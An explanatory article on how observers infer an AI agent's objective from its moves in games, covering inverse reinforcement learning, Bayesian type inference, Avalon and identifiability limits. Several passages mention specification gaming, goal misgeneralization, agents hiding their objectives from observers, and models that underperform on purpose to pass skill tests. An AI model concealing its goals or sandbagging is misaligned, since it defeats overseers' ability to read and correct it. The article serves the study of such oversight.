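# Inferring an AI agent's true objective from its strategic play

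## What it means to infer an objective from play

Inferring an objective from play means using a record of an agent's moves, made with or against others, to work out what the agent is trying to achieve. The observer usually knows the rules as well. The agent might be a poker program, a StarCraft bot or a language model haggling over a price.

The problem also comes up outside games. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) gives the examples of a defender facing an attacker, a self-driving car among other drivers, and a wildlife agency trying to stop poachers. In each, someone must predict how another party will behave once circumstances change, and past moves are a poor guide without knowing what that party was trying to achieve.

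### Some terms from game theory

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which several players make choices and the result for each depends on the choices of all, such as an auction or a trade negotiation. A payoff is the number the game assigns to a player for each outcome. A policy is the rule a player uses to pick a move in each situation, and it may involve chance. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock soon loses to anyone paying attention, and the safe course is to throw each shape with probability one third. Game theorists call this kind of randomised choice a mixed strategy. Rock-paper-scissors is also a zero-sum game, meaning the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player wins the other loses. Most bargaining is not zero-sum, since both sides can do better with a deal than without one.

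A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each either confess or lie. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which each serves 7 years if both confess and 2 years if both lie. If only one confesses, that one serves 1 year and the liar serves 8. Confessing always shortens a suspect's own sentence, from 2 years to 1 if the other lies and from 8 to 7 if the other confesses. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to confess, although both would prefer the outcome in which they lie and serve 2 years each.

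Suppose an observer sees a suspect confess and wants to know why. A suspect who wants the shortest sentence for itself confesses whatever the other does. So does a suspect who wants the other to suffer, since confessing raises the other's sentence from 2 years to 8, or from 1 to 7. A suspect who wanted to keep the combined total low would have lied. The confession is therefore evidence against concern for the pair, but the observer can't tell from it whether the suspect is selfish or spiteful.

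Many game-playing systems learn their policies by reinforcement learning, adjusting them through trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Zhang and colleagues credit self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. An agent trained this way may never have met an opponent unlike itself before the games an observer sees.

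### Payoff, training reward and objective

People use the word "objective" for the payoff in the rules, the reward that developers used in training, and the goal that an agent pursues once it is in use. In the strict sense, only the last is the agent's objective, which is what the agent is trying to bring about through its choices.

A hypothetical poker program shows how an agent's payoff, training reward and objective can differ. The game is scored in chips, but chip counts vary a lot over a short run, so the developers reward the program with one point for every hand it wins, whatever the size of the pot. In self-play, its copies fold readily to large bets, and the program learns to bet large until the other side folds. Against people who call, it still bets large with weak hands and loses both chips and hands. Its payoff is chips, its training reward was hands won, and its objective, as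 far as anyone can tell from the play, is to make opponents fold.

Both gaps occur in real systems. Google DeepMind (2020) calls behaviour that satisfies the letter of a stated objective without the result its designers intended "specification gaming", and had collected around 60 examples. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the gap between training reward and pursued goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

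Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's "behavioural objective", which a perfect analysis of its behaviour would recover, from any objective that the system represents internally and uses to search for actions. Play is evidence about the behavioural objective. Two systems that would act alike in every situation look the same to someone who sees only their moves, even if they work differently inside. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that, arguably, anything has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, since a bottle cap is optimal for the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. An objective is therefore worth attributing only if it predicts moves that the observer has not yet seen.

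Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can be described at different levels of detail. A tennis player's goal, for example, might be to win or to win by a certain margin. The same problem arises in Go, where programs that learned only from wins and losses give up points when they are ahead and often win narrowly. Those moves look like blunders if an observer assumes the programs are trying to maximize their margin, but not if the observer assumes they are just trying to win.

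As the objection says, an observer always interprets the record using a list of candidate goals and a model. The objection is weaker where rival descriptions predict different moves, because observers can then test them. The CoinRun agents' behaviour fitted both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end", and further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right".

### Predicting moves, recognising goals and recovering rewards

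Researchers have studied three related tasks whose names overlap confusingly. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, lists "intent recognition" and "plan recognition" as synonyms of its subject. The tasks differ in what they need and what they return.

Opponent modelling estimates how another player will act. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes a model as taking in part of the interaction history and returning a prediction about the other agent, in the simplest case the probability of each possible next move. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, counts how often the opponent has made each move and treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy. The term "opponent modelling" took hold in work on chess and similar contests, and Albrecht and Stone also use it for predictions of goals and beliefs. But a method can predict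 moves, or play well, without inferring the opponent's goals or beliefs.

An experiment on language models shows how wide that gap can be. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places against algorithms whose beliefs the researchers could read directly. The seeker scores +1 for choosing the hider's place and −1 otherwise, and the hider scores the reverse. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves raised its score in both roles against an opponent from its training. Yet in a small test of six recorded matches, its reports of opponents' beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess (a mean squared error of 0.016 against 0.011). GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, was far better at using an opponent's belief than at inferring it. It chose the best reply in 67% of decisions from the history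 alone and in 96% when the researchers told it the opponent's true belief. These tests concern beliefs, and the rules fixed the opponents' goals, but for goals too, a good score against a player is weak evidence of understanding that player.

Goal recognition is the task of identifying which goal, from a finite set of candidates, an agent is pursuing. In the standard definition, given in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the input consists of a description of how actions change the world, a starting state, the candidate goals, and a sequence of observed actions, possibly with gaps. Early systems compared the actions with a library of known plans. According to *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026), Ramirez and Geffner replaced the library with a planning program in 2009. Under their approach, a goal counts as more likely when the observed actions fit an efficient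 way of reaching it.

Two of the usual assumptions matter a good deal for games. Classical planning assumes that only the agent's actions change the world, which rules out an opponent. Albrecht and Stone note that most recognition methods assume the agent does not know it is being watched. Also, if the list of candidate goals omits the true one, the method will still return one of the others.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes observed behaviour and a description of the environment, and returns a reward function. This function assigns a number to each situation or action, chosen so that the observed behaviour would be a good way to collect reward. Because IRL doesn't choose from a list of goals, its result can express trade-offs that such a list leaves out. For the invented poker program, an opponent model might show that the program bets large on 70% of weak hands. A goal recogniser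 with the options "win chips", "win hands" and "force folds" would return "force folds". IRL might return a reward function that gives a little for each chip and a lot for each fold, and an observer could use it to work out how large a pot the program would give up for one more fold.

### Where IRL and inverse planning came from

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which a single agent's actions affect which state comes next and each state has a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy for a given reward, whereas Ng and Russell asked which rewards would make a given policy the best one. They had in mind teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

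They immediately encountered a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. From all the rewards that fit, they chose one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, which can be done efficiently by linear programming. This gives a usable answer, but the method is a convention for choosing among explanations and provides no evidence that the agent has the selected reward.

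Cognitive scientists came to a similar idea from the study of how people read one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that an onlooker carries a rough model of how a rational agent would act on each possible goal and runs the model backwards. Their later paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), called the approach Bayesian inverse planning and listed inverse reinforcement learning among its keywords. The backwards step is Bayes' rule:

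$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

Suppose the poker program makes a large bet with a weak hand against someone who rarely folds. A program whose objective is to win chips might do this 5% of the time, and one whose objective is to make opponents fold might do it 60% of the time. The bet is then 12 times as probable under the second objective, so an observer who started with even odds should put the probability of that objective at about 92%. This result depends on the 5% and the 60%, which come from the observer's model of how goals produce moves. Such models usually make better moves more likely without ruling out worse ones, as in the logit response.

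Inverse planning assigns probabilities to possible goals, whereas Ng and Russell's method returned a single reward. Researchers soon applied it to situations with more than one agent. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) used it to model how people judge whether one character is helping or hindering another's attempt to get up a hill or open a box. The helper's goal refers to the other character's goal, so an onlooker has to infer both.

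### What changes when there are other players

Arora and Doshi's 2021 survey found that most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods model a single agent in a Markov decision process. That agent's best action depends on its reward and on how its environment works, so an observer who knows how the environment works can infer the reward from the agent's actions. When other players are present, the best action also depends on what they do.

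A small change to the hide-and-seek game shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the seeker comes to value a catch at the first hiding place at 3 instead of 1, and nothing else changes. In the Nash equilibrium, the seeker still searches each place half the time. Each player has to randomise so that the other has no reason to favour either place, so the seeker's probabilities depend on the hider's payoffs, which have not changed. An observer who studied only the seeker's moves would therefore find no trace of its new objective. The hider's behaviour does change, because it now uses the first place a third of the time instead of half.

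The opponents on record also matter. Bergerault and colleagues point out that watching an agent against one fixed opponent reveals its preferences only in that interaction. Rewards that explain the record equally well (the feasible set) can lead to different responses once the opponent changes its policy. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data from a single fixed opponent is enough to choose a good strategy against the agent. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin call the problem of inferring several players' motives from their interaction "inverse games", and their method starts with a game-theoretic model of all the players.

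Some agents gain by being misread. A mouse alone in a maze has no reason to hide that it wants the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse that competes for the same cheese and sees the first one walk away from it. The first mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. The second can't tell which without some idea of how the first one reasons, including what the first expects its rival to conclude. Poker players also gain by bluffing, and negotiators who reveal how much a deal is worth to them tend to get worse terms. An agent that knows it is being observed might hide its objective from the observer as well as from its rivals.

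Before reading the record of play, an observer therefore lists the objectives the agent might have, chooses a model of how each would produce moves, and checks whether that kind of play could tell them apart. Reading the record works differently for poker hands, replays of StarCraft and combat games, bargaining offers, and the promises and orders of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiated alliances. If several explanations still fit the record, the observer can choose new opponents against which they predict different moves, while allowing for the possibility that the agent hides its aims. The last cases are language models with secret objectives, first in social games and then in audits where investigators search a model for a goal that its developers trained it to conceal.

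## Listing the objectives the agent might have

An observer has to decide which objectives to consider before treating any move as evidence. The simplest choice is a short list, such as the three goals discussed earlier for the invented poker program: winning chips, winning hands and forcing folds. The result is easy to interpret, and the observer may need only a few hands to reach it. But the list has no matching entry if the program's objective combines winning chips and forcing folds.

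A weighted sum covers such mixtures. The observer chooses some measurable quantities, called features, and assumes that the agent's reward is

$$R = w_1 \times \text{chips won} + w_2 \times \text{hands won} + w_3 \times \text{folds forced}$$

Only the weights are unknown, and an observer can estimate them from choices that trade one feature against another, such as offers in a negotiation. The formula leaves out any goal that isn't captured by its features. Suppose the program is trying to keep a weak opponent at the table for as long as possible. It will bet gently and let the opponent win some hands, and an observer using these three features will read that as an odd set of weights, perhaps with a negative weight on hands won.

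The broadest option is to allow any reward function, with a separate number for every situation. This leaves out few objectives, but the analyst has to estimate far more numbers from the record of play, and the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found, where many reward functions explain the same behavior, is at its worst. A reward that depends only on the current position still can't express revenge for a betrayal ten turns ago, unless the description of the position includes the history.

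One compromise, used in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019), is to keep a finite list but give each entry its own continuous parameters. An observer could then estimate, for example, how much risk a chip-seeking player accepts. The method explicitly assumes that the true entry is on the list.

### Updating the odds move by move

Game theorists call the entries on such a list types, a term from John Harsanyi's 1967 work on players who lack information about one another. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a complete program that takes in the history of play and returns a probability for each possible move. Each entry therefore combines an objective with a way of pursuing it, so an agent that wants chips and plays well is a different type from one that wants chips and plays badly.

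Bayesian updating over the list works as follows:

1. Give each candidate a starting probability, called the prior.
2. When the agent moves, look up how probable that move was under each candidate.
3. Multiply each candidate's probability by that number, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Use the result as the starting point for the next move.

With only two candidates, it is easier to keep track of the odds. Suppose a program makes a certain raise 10% of the time under objective A and 20% of the time under objective B, and that B is true. Every raise doubles the odds in favour of B. Every decision without a raise multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, which lowers them by a ninth. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, and the unit of evidence is then the nat. The average evidence per decision is

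$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.139 - 0.094 \approx 0.044 \text{ nats}$$

If the observer starts with even odds, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln 100, or about 4.6, nats of evidence, which is about 104 decisions. If the observer starts by giving B a probability of 1 in 1,000, reaching the same odds takes about 11.5 nats, or 259 decisions.

These are averages, and luck matters a good deal. The program raises 20 times in 100 decisions on average, which brings the odds to about 85 to 1. But about one run in eight has 15 raises or fewer, and 15 raises bring the odds to only 1.5 to 1. Only decisions of this kind count, because a hand that the program would play the same way under both objectives provides no evidence.

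When a move is much more likely under one objective than another, far fewer decisions are needed to tell them apart. The large bet in the earlier poker example, with a probability of 60% under one objective and 5% under the other, yields about 1.14 nats per decision, so four decisions are enough. Albrecht and Stone describe this situation when they write that beliefs can often settle on the true type after only a few observations, provided that the true type, or one close enough to it, is on the list.

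The prior matters less as evidence accumulates, but a candidate objective that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy build on a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, which guarantees that a Bayesian player's predictions approach the truth if the player gives some probability to everything that can really happen. The guarantee covers only predictions, not objectives, because two objectives that lead to the same play keep their original relative odds no matter how much play is observed.

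### When the true objective is missing

Now suppose the program has an objective C, which is not on the list and makes it raise 40% of the time. The odds still move towards B, by about 0.21 nats per decision, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed candidates with one another, and B fits the program's play better than A does. The observer reaches 100 to 1 in favour of B after about 22 decisions, nearly five times as fast as if B were true.

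*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same failure in robotics. A person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to keep farther away from her, but distance from her is not among the objectives the robot can consider. The robot takes the push as evidence about the objectives it does have, and learns something she didn't intend. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot is only uncertain about which objective on its list is right.

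*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), by the same group, extends that work by having the robot estimate a rationality parameter along with the objective. The parameter measures how reliably a person picks actions that serve her goal, from zero for random behaviour to infinity for perfect choices. If the estimate is low under every candidate objective, none of them explains her behaviour well, and her real goal is probably missing from the list. The robot should then learn little from her input.

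The sign is useful but far from reliable, because a clumsy agent also gets a low score even when its objective is on the list. Bobu and colleagues point out the opposite error, in which a wrong candidate explains the behaviour fairly well and the unexplained part is mistaken for noise. They expect this to happen more often with richer classes of objectives, so widening the class makes it less likely that the true objective is missing, but harder to notice when it is.

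The poker example shows both cases. If C produces raises 40% of the time, the observer sees about 9 raises in 22 decisions where B predicts between 4 and 5, which should arouse suspicion. If C produces them 17% of the time, the observer needs about 229 decisions to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of B. By then the program has raised about 39 times where B predicts 46, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The observer is now confident in the wrong objective, and checking B's predictions doesn't reveal the error. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy developed an automatic test of this general kind, which compares a type's predictions with the observed moves during play, but any such test needs enough data to detect the difference.

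Another remedy is to let the list grow. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method called GOOD, in which a language model role-plays the user under each candidate goal to estimate how likely the user's remarks would be. The method uses these estimates to update each goal's probability by Bayes' rule, and it adds and drops candidates as the conversation goes on. The list can still contain only goals the model generates. The method also relies on what the user tells it, and an opponent in a game such as poker has no reason to provide that information.

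### Avalon, where the rules supply the list

In a hidden-role game, players secretly belong to teams with opposed goals, and the rules state what the teams are and how many players are on each. The observer can therefore list every objective a player might have, and the random deal of role cards sets the prior probability of each.

*The Resistance: Avalon* is the game researchers have studied most closely in this way. In the five-player version, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies, who know each other's identity. One Resistance player, Merlin, also knows everyone's role. In each of up to five rounds, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes on it openly. If the team is approved, each member secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance players must choose success, but one choice of failure is enough to make the mission fail. Everyone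 learns how many players chose failure, but not which ones. The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Resistance wins unless one of the spies, the Assassin, then correctly names Merlin.

Some of the inference requires only logic. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five players, two of them evil. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve is good. The observer still needs probabilities to judge which member of each pair is evil.

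DeepRole, a program by Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, combines the two. There are 10 possible pairs of spies, 3 possible Merlins for each pair and 2 possible Assassins, which makes 60 assignments of roles. DeepRole starts with equal probability on each and updates by the rule

$$P(\text{roles} \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\text{roles}) \times [\text{1 if possible, 0 if not}] \times \prod_{i} P(\text{player } i\text{'s moves} \mid \text{roles})$$

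The last term is a product, over the five players, of how likely each one's proposals, votes and mission choices would be under a given assignment. Because it treats the players separately, it can leave some probability on an assignment that the record rules out, such as one in which both members of a failed mission belong to the Resistance. The middle term removes those assignments. DeepRole also uses deduction to fill in hidden moves. If a mission fails and only one of its members can be a spy, that member must have sabotaged it.

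To estimate how likely a spy is to vote for a certain team, DeepRole needs a model of how spies play. It computes one by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that plays a game against itself many times. At each decision, CFR adds up how much better each available move would have done than the current policy, then chooses the moves with the largest totals more often. This process leads to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but isn't guaranteed to with five players, and Serrino and colleagues tested whether it would work anyway. Avalon is too large to search to the end, with at least 10<sup>56</sup> distinct situations from the players' points of view. DeepRole therefore searches only a limited way ahead and uses 45 neural networks, trained without any human games, to estimate each side's chances from there.

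Serrino and colleagues compared DeepRole with rival bots by adding each as the fifth player to various groups of four. In most cases, DeepRole won more often than any of the rivals. A version with a simpler neural network and no logical step was the weakest of the variants they compared.

DeepRole also played 2,189 games with people on a popular Avalon website, ignoring the chat and sending no messages. When it joined four humans, it won 60% of 80 games, compared with 48% for a human in the same seat. The Resistance games are the better test of inference, since spies know the teams from the start. DeepRole won 51% of those and humans 40%, but DeepRole played only 37, so the difference could easily be luck. The evidence is stronger for groups with four DeepRole agents, where a fifth DeepRole won 34% of its Resistance games and a human won 26%, over thousands of games. But in those groups,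 the fifth DeepRole had the advantage that its opponents played just as its model assumed.

Winning also takes more than reading the other players correctly, so DeepRole's beliefs are more direct evidence of how well it reads them. In games with four humans where the missions succeeded, the probability DeepRole assigned to the true pair of spies rose quickly. When three missions failed, it was often because DeepRole had not worked out who the spies were. When Serrino and colleagues gave it records of all-human games from one Resistance player's point of view, this probability again rose as the game went on.

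An observer who holds no role card has a harder time. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, built a solver that rules out impossible role assignments and scores the rest by what players claim and how they vote. On recorded six-player games between humans, it gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.34 from public information, against 0.27 for random guessing. This measure is demanding because it covers exact roles and includes the early rounds. Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, found that human readers of six games from the same collection identified the evil players far better than chance. The public record therefore probably holds more information than the solver extracted.

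### How well a hidden player can do

The rules of Avalon also make it possible to calculate how much a perfect spy gives away. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed exact equilibria for versions with five and six players. Their analysis allows private messages between players and assumes that the spies know the Resistance's strategy and respond optimally.

Without Merlin, the Resistance wins the five-player game only 30% of the time. Just one of the ten possible trios is free of spies, and the Resistance in effect gets three attempts to find it. Discussion doesn't improve on blind guessing, because the spies talk and vote exactly as Resistance players would. They give themselves away only by sabotaging missions, which they must do to win.

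When Merlin is added, the Resistance always completes three missions, and the spies can win only by naming Merlin. They have three candidates and guess correctly a third of the time, so the Resistance wins 67% of games. DeepRole agents playing the same set of roles among themselves won only 34% of their games as the Resistance. These agents couldn't talk, so much of the gap probably comes from the private channel, which lets Merlin pass on information without being exposed. If one spy is hidden from Merlin, the Resistance's equilibrium win rate falls to 41%.

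### Why this doesn't carry over directly

Harsanyi's approach was controversial at first. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, who got this account from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, say the dispute was over the assumption that players know from the start how likely each type is. The assumption holds in Avalon, where roles are dealt from a known set of cards. A negotiating agent's objective doesn't come from a known set, so the observer has to make up both the list of possible objectives and the prior. In the raise example, changing the prior from even odds to 1 in 1,000 increased the number of decisions required from 104 to 259.

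The logical shortcuts are also lost. We can rule out Eve only because there are exactly two evil players, and an observer of five trading bots has no such number. Avalon's rules also define each team's goal, which lets CFR work out how a spy would play. Rahimirad and colleagues instead trained a network on more than 100,000 recorded games to estimate who is evil from proposals, votes and results. That works because the true roles are known for every recorded game. For an AI agent whose objective is in doubt, there is usually no comparable collection of past games with known objectives.

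## Choosing a model of how goals turn into moves

Suppose a poker program folds a flush that would have won the hand. It may be trying to win chips and have misjudged its cards, or it may be trying to make its opponent win. More folds like this won't show which explanation is right unless the observer assumes something about how well the program plays. The observer therefore needs a rule for how each possible objective turns into moves, which researchers call a behavioural model. The probabilities of 5% and 60% in the earlier poker example came from such a model.

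### Perfect play and noisy play

The strictest assumption is that the agent always makes the best move available. Let $U(a)$ be the payoff an agent expects from move $a$, averaged over what the other players might do:

$$U(a) = \sum_b P(\text{others play } b) \times u(a, b)$$

An agent that plays an exact best response uses only moves with the highest $U(a)$. If every player does so at once, their policies form a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, writing $\pi_i$ for player $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's, this means that for every alternative $\pi_i'$:

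$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \geq U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

If we assume that the agent always plays the best move for its objective, each move rules out every objective for which another move would have been better. Inference is fast, but a single mistake by the agent permanently rules out its true objective.

The logit response allows for slips:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\eta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\eta U(a')}}$$

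Here η is the rationality parameter from the robot study described earlier. Higher values bring the agent closer to an exact best response. If one move is worth one point more than another, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it when η is 1, and about 20 times as likely when η is 3. When all players give logit responses to one another, their policies form a quantal response equilibrium.

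The choice between these models matters in the hide-and-seek game described earlier, where the seeker came to value a catch at the first hiding place at 3 instead of 1. In the Nash equilibrium, this change did not affect the seeker's own moves. In the quantal response equilibrium with η at 1 for both players, the seeker searches the first place 60% of the time, and the hider uses it 40% of the time. A noisy hider doesn't avoid the first place enough to cancel out the seeker's preference for it. With η at 5, the seeker searches the first place 53% of the time, so a better player's moves reveal less about its preference.

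The observer's conclusion also depends on the value of η. Suppose the observer knows that the seeker values a catch at the second place at 1 and a miss at −1, and sees the 60% and 40% frequencies. The observer then infers that the seeker values a catch at the first place at about 3 if it assumes η is 1, about 4 if it assumes 0.5, and about 2.5 if it assumes 2.

### Judging play by regret

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, avoid specifying exactly how players choose. They use regret, which is how much a player would have gained on average by changing its play in a consistent way, such as making move $y$ whenever it had made move $x$. If $\sigma$ is the observed play, $w$ is a set of weights on known features of the outcomes, and $f$ is a change that some player $i$ could make, the regret is

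$$R(\sigma, w) = \max_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\left[u_i(f(a_i), a_{-i}; w) - u_i(a; w)\right]$$

If no player could gain more than ε by deviating, the play is an ε-correlated equilibrium. "Correlated" means that players may coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light.

In the hide-and-seek record, if a catch at the first place is worth 3 to the seeker, it could gain 0.16 points per round by always searching there. If that catch is worth 1, the seeker could gain 0.24 by always searching the second place. This missed gain, or regret, is smaller for a value of 3, so that value fits the record better. But low regret can't identify the objective by itself, because the all-zero reward, which Ng and Russell recognized as a problem, gives no regret however the seeker plays.

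Waugh and colleagues instead look for a prediction of play, $\hat\sigma$, that has no more regret than the observed play under every possible weighting:

$$R(\hat\sigma, w) \leq R(\sigma, w) \quad \text{for all } w$$

Many predictions usually meet this condition, and the method selects the one with maximum entropy, which spreads its probabilities most evenly. The method extends to new games with the same features, assuming that players with low regret in one game will have low regret in the other. The calculation also produces weights that an observer can interpret as a reward, but the guarantees apply only to the predictions.

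Afriat's theorem, from economics, gives a test of whether any objective fits the choices of an agent that spends a budget on goods whose prices vary, as Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. Suppose a trading agent has 10 credits. When wood costs 2 and stone costs 1, it buys 4 wood and 2 stone, although 2 wood and 4 stone would have cost only 8. When the prices are reversed, it buys 2 wood and 4 stone, although its earlier purchase would now have cost only 8. Each time, the agent passed up a cheaper bundle that it bought on the other occasion, so no utility function that rises with both goods can explain both purchases.

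By the theorem, such a utility function exists exactly when the record contains no contradictory cycle of this kind, whatever its length. A computer can check this quickly. But many utility functions fit a record that passes, since any two that rank the bundles in the same order fit equally well. The record of an agent that makes the same mistake every time can also pass.

### Why simplicity can't separate goals from errors

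Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's skill and its objective. They describe an agent as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy. They assume the observer already knows the agent's policy $\pi$, meaning what it would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. Any pair for which $p(R) = \pi$ fits the behaviour perfectly. Every reward is part of at least one such pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

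Such a planner looks contrived, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. They then consider three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The planner always produces the observed policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.
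- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.

A program can write out each of these absurd explanations by describing the policy and adding a few lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because applying its planner to its reward reproduces the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation also has to specify which errors the agent makes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer than the absurd ones.

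Reversing both signs leaves the moves unchanged, because an agent that wants to lose chips and always does the opposite of what would serve that goal makes the same moves as one that wants chips and plays well. The two explanations are almost equally long, so an observer who prefers simpler explanations can't even tell whether the agent wants chips. These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language that made the sensible explanation shorter, but they would first have to know which explanation that was.

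Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only with four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he probably has the tens because he is so confident. In this hand, the two possible rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read her decision procedure might be able to tell which reward she has by checking whether she calls when she thinks she will probably win or when she thinks she will probably lose. But they would need to know what the quantities in the procedure stand for.

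### Measuring an AI agent's skill separately

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inference is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for the smallest set that would make it possible to infer goals from data.

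Another approach is to learn the behavioural model from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews two attempts to deal with human irrationality. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties. In 2021, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human biases can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce these errors.

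AI agents are easier to study this way because an observer can often run the same system on many tasks. A language model that plays poker can be asked to win chips, then to win as many hands as possible, then to lose. If its play changes to suit each goal, the observer can rule out a planner that ignores its reward. An observer can sometimes recognize skill without knowing the goal. The CoinRun agents dodged obstacles competently, so clumsiness was a poor explanation for their missing the coin.

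These tests don't rule out a model that wants the opposite of every goal it receives and always acts against its own wishes, because it would get the same scores as a model that wants and pursues those goals. To rule it out, the observer has to assume that the model adopts the stated goal during the tests. That assumption is reasonable for most systems, but it fails for one that underperforms on purpose.

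The agent's skill in tests also has to match its skill in the game. In the hide-and-seek experiments by Xie, Zhao and Wilson, GPT-5.4 found the best reply much more often when the researchers told it its opponent's belief than when it had to infer that belief. An observer who measured its skill with the belief supplied would expect far too few mistakes in a game where it had to infer the belief. A useful skill test requires the agent to infer whatever it must infer in play.

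### How wrong the model can be

Even a well-tested behavioural model will be slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors still let the observer infer a usable reward. They studied a single agent in a Markov decision process and assumed unlimited data. Their results cover exact best play, the logit response, and maximum causal entropy, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

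| The observer assumes | How the agent may differ | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best play | Not at all | No guarantee after any departure |
| Logit response | A different η | The ranking of all policies |
| Logit response | Any rule that makes the best moves the most likely and gives every move some chance | Which policies are best |
| Maximum causal entropy | A different weight on the bonus | The ranking of all policies |

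The logit response is therefore much safer than exact best play. But the observer can be sure of identifying the best policies only if the agent's best moves are still its most common ones, and a program that regularly folds winning flushes breaks that condition. A reward that ranks policies correctly against the opponents on record may also rank them wrongly against others. In the hide-and-seek example, the estimates of 2.5, 3 and 4 all make the first place better to search when the hider uses it 40% of the time. If the hider used it 35% of the time, a seeker with a value of 3 would still prefer the first place, but one with a value of 2.5 would prefer the second.

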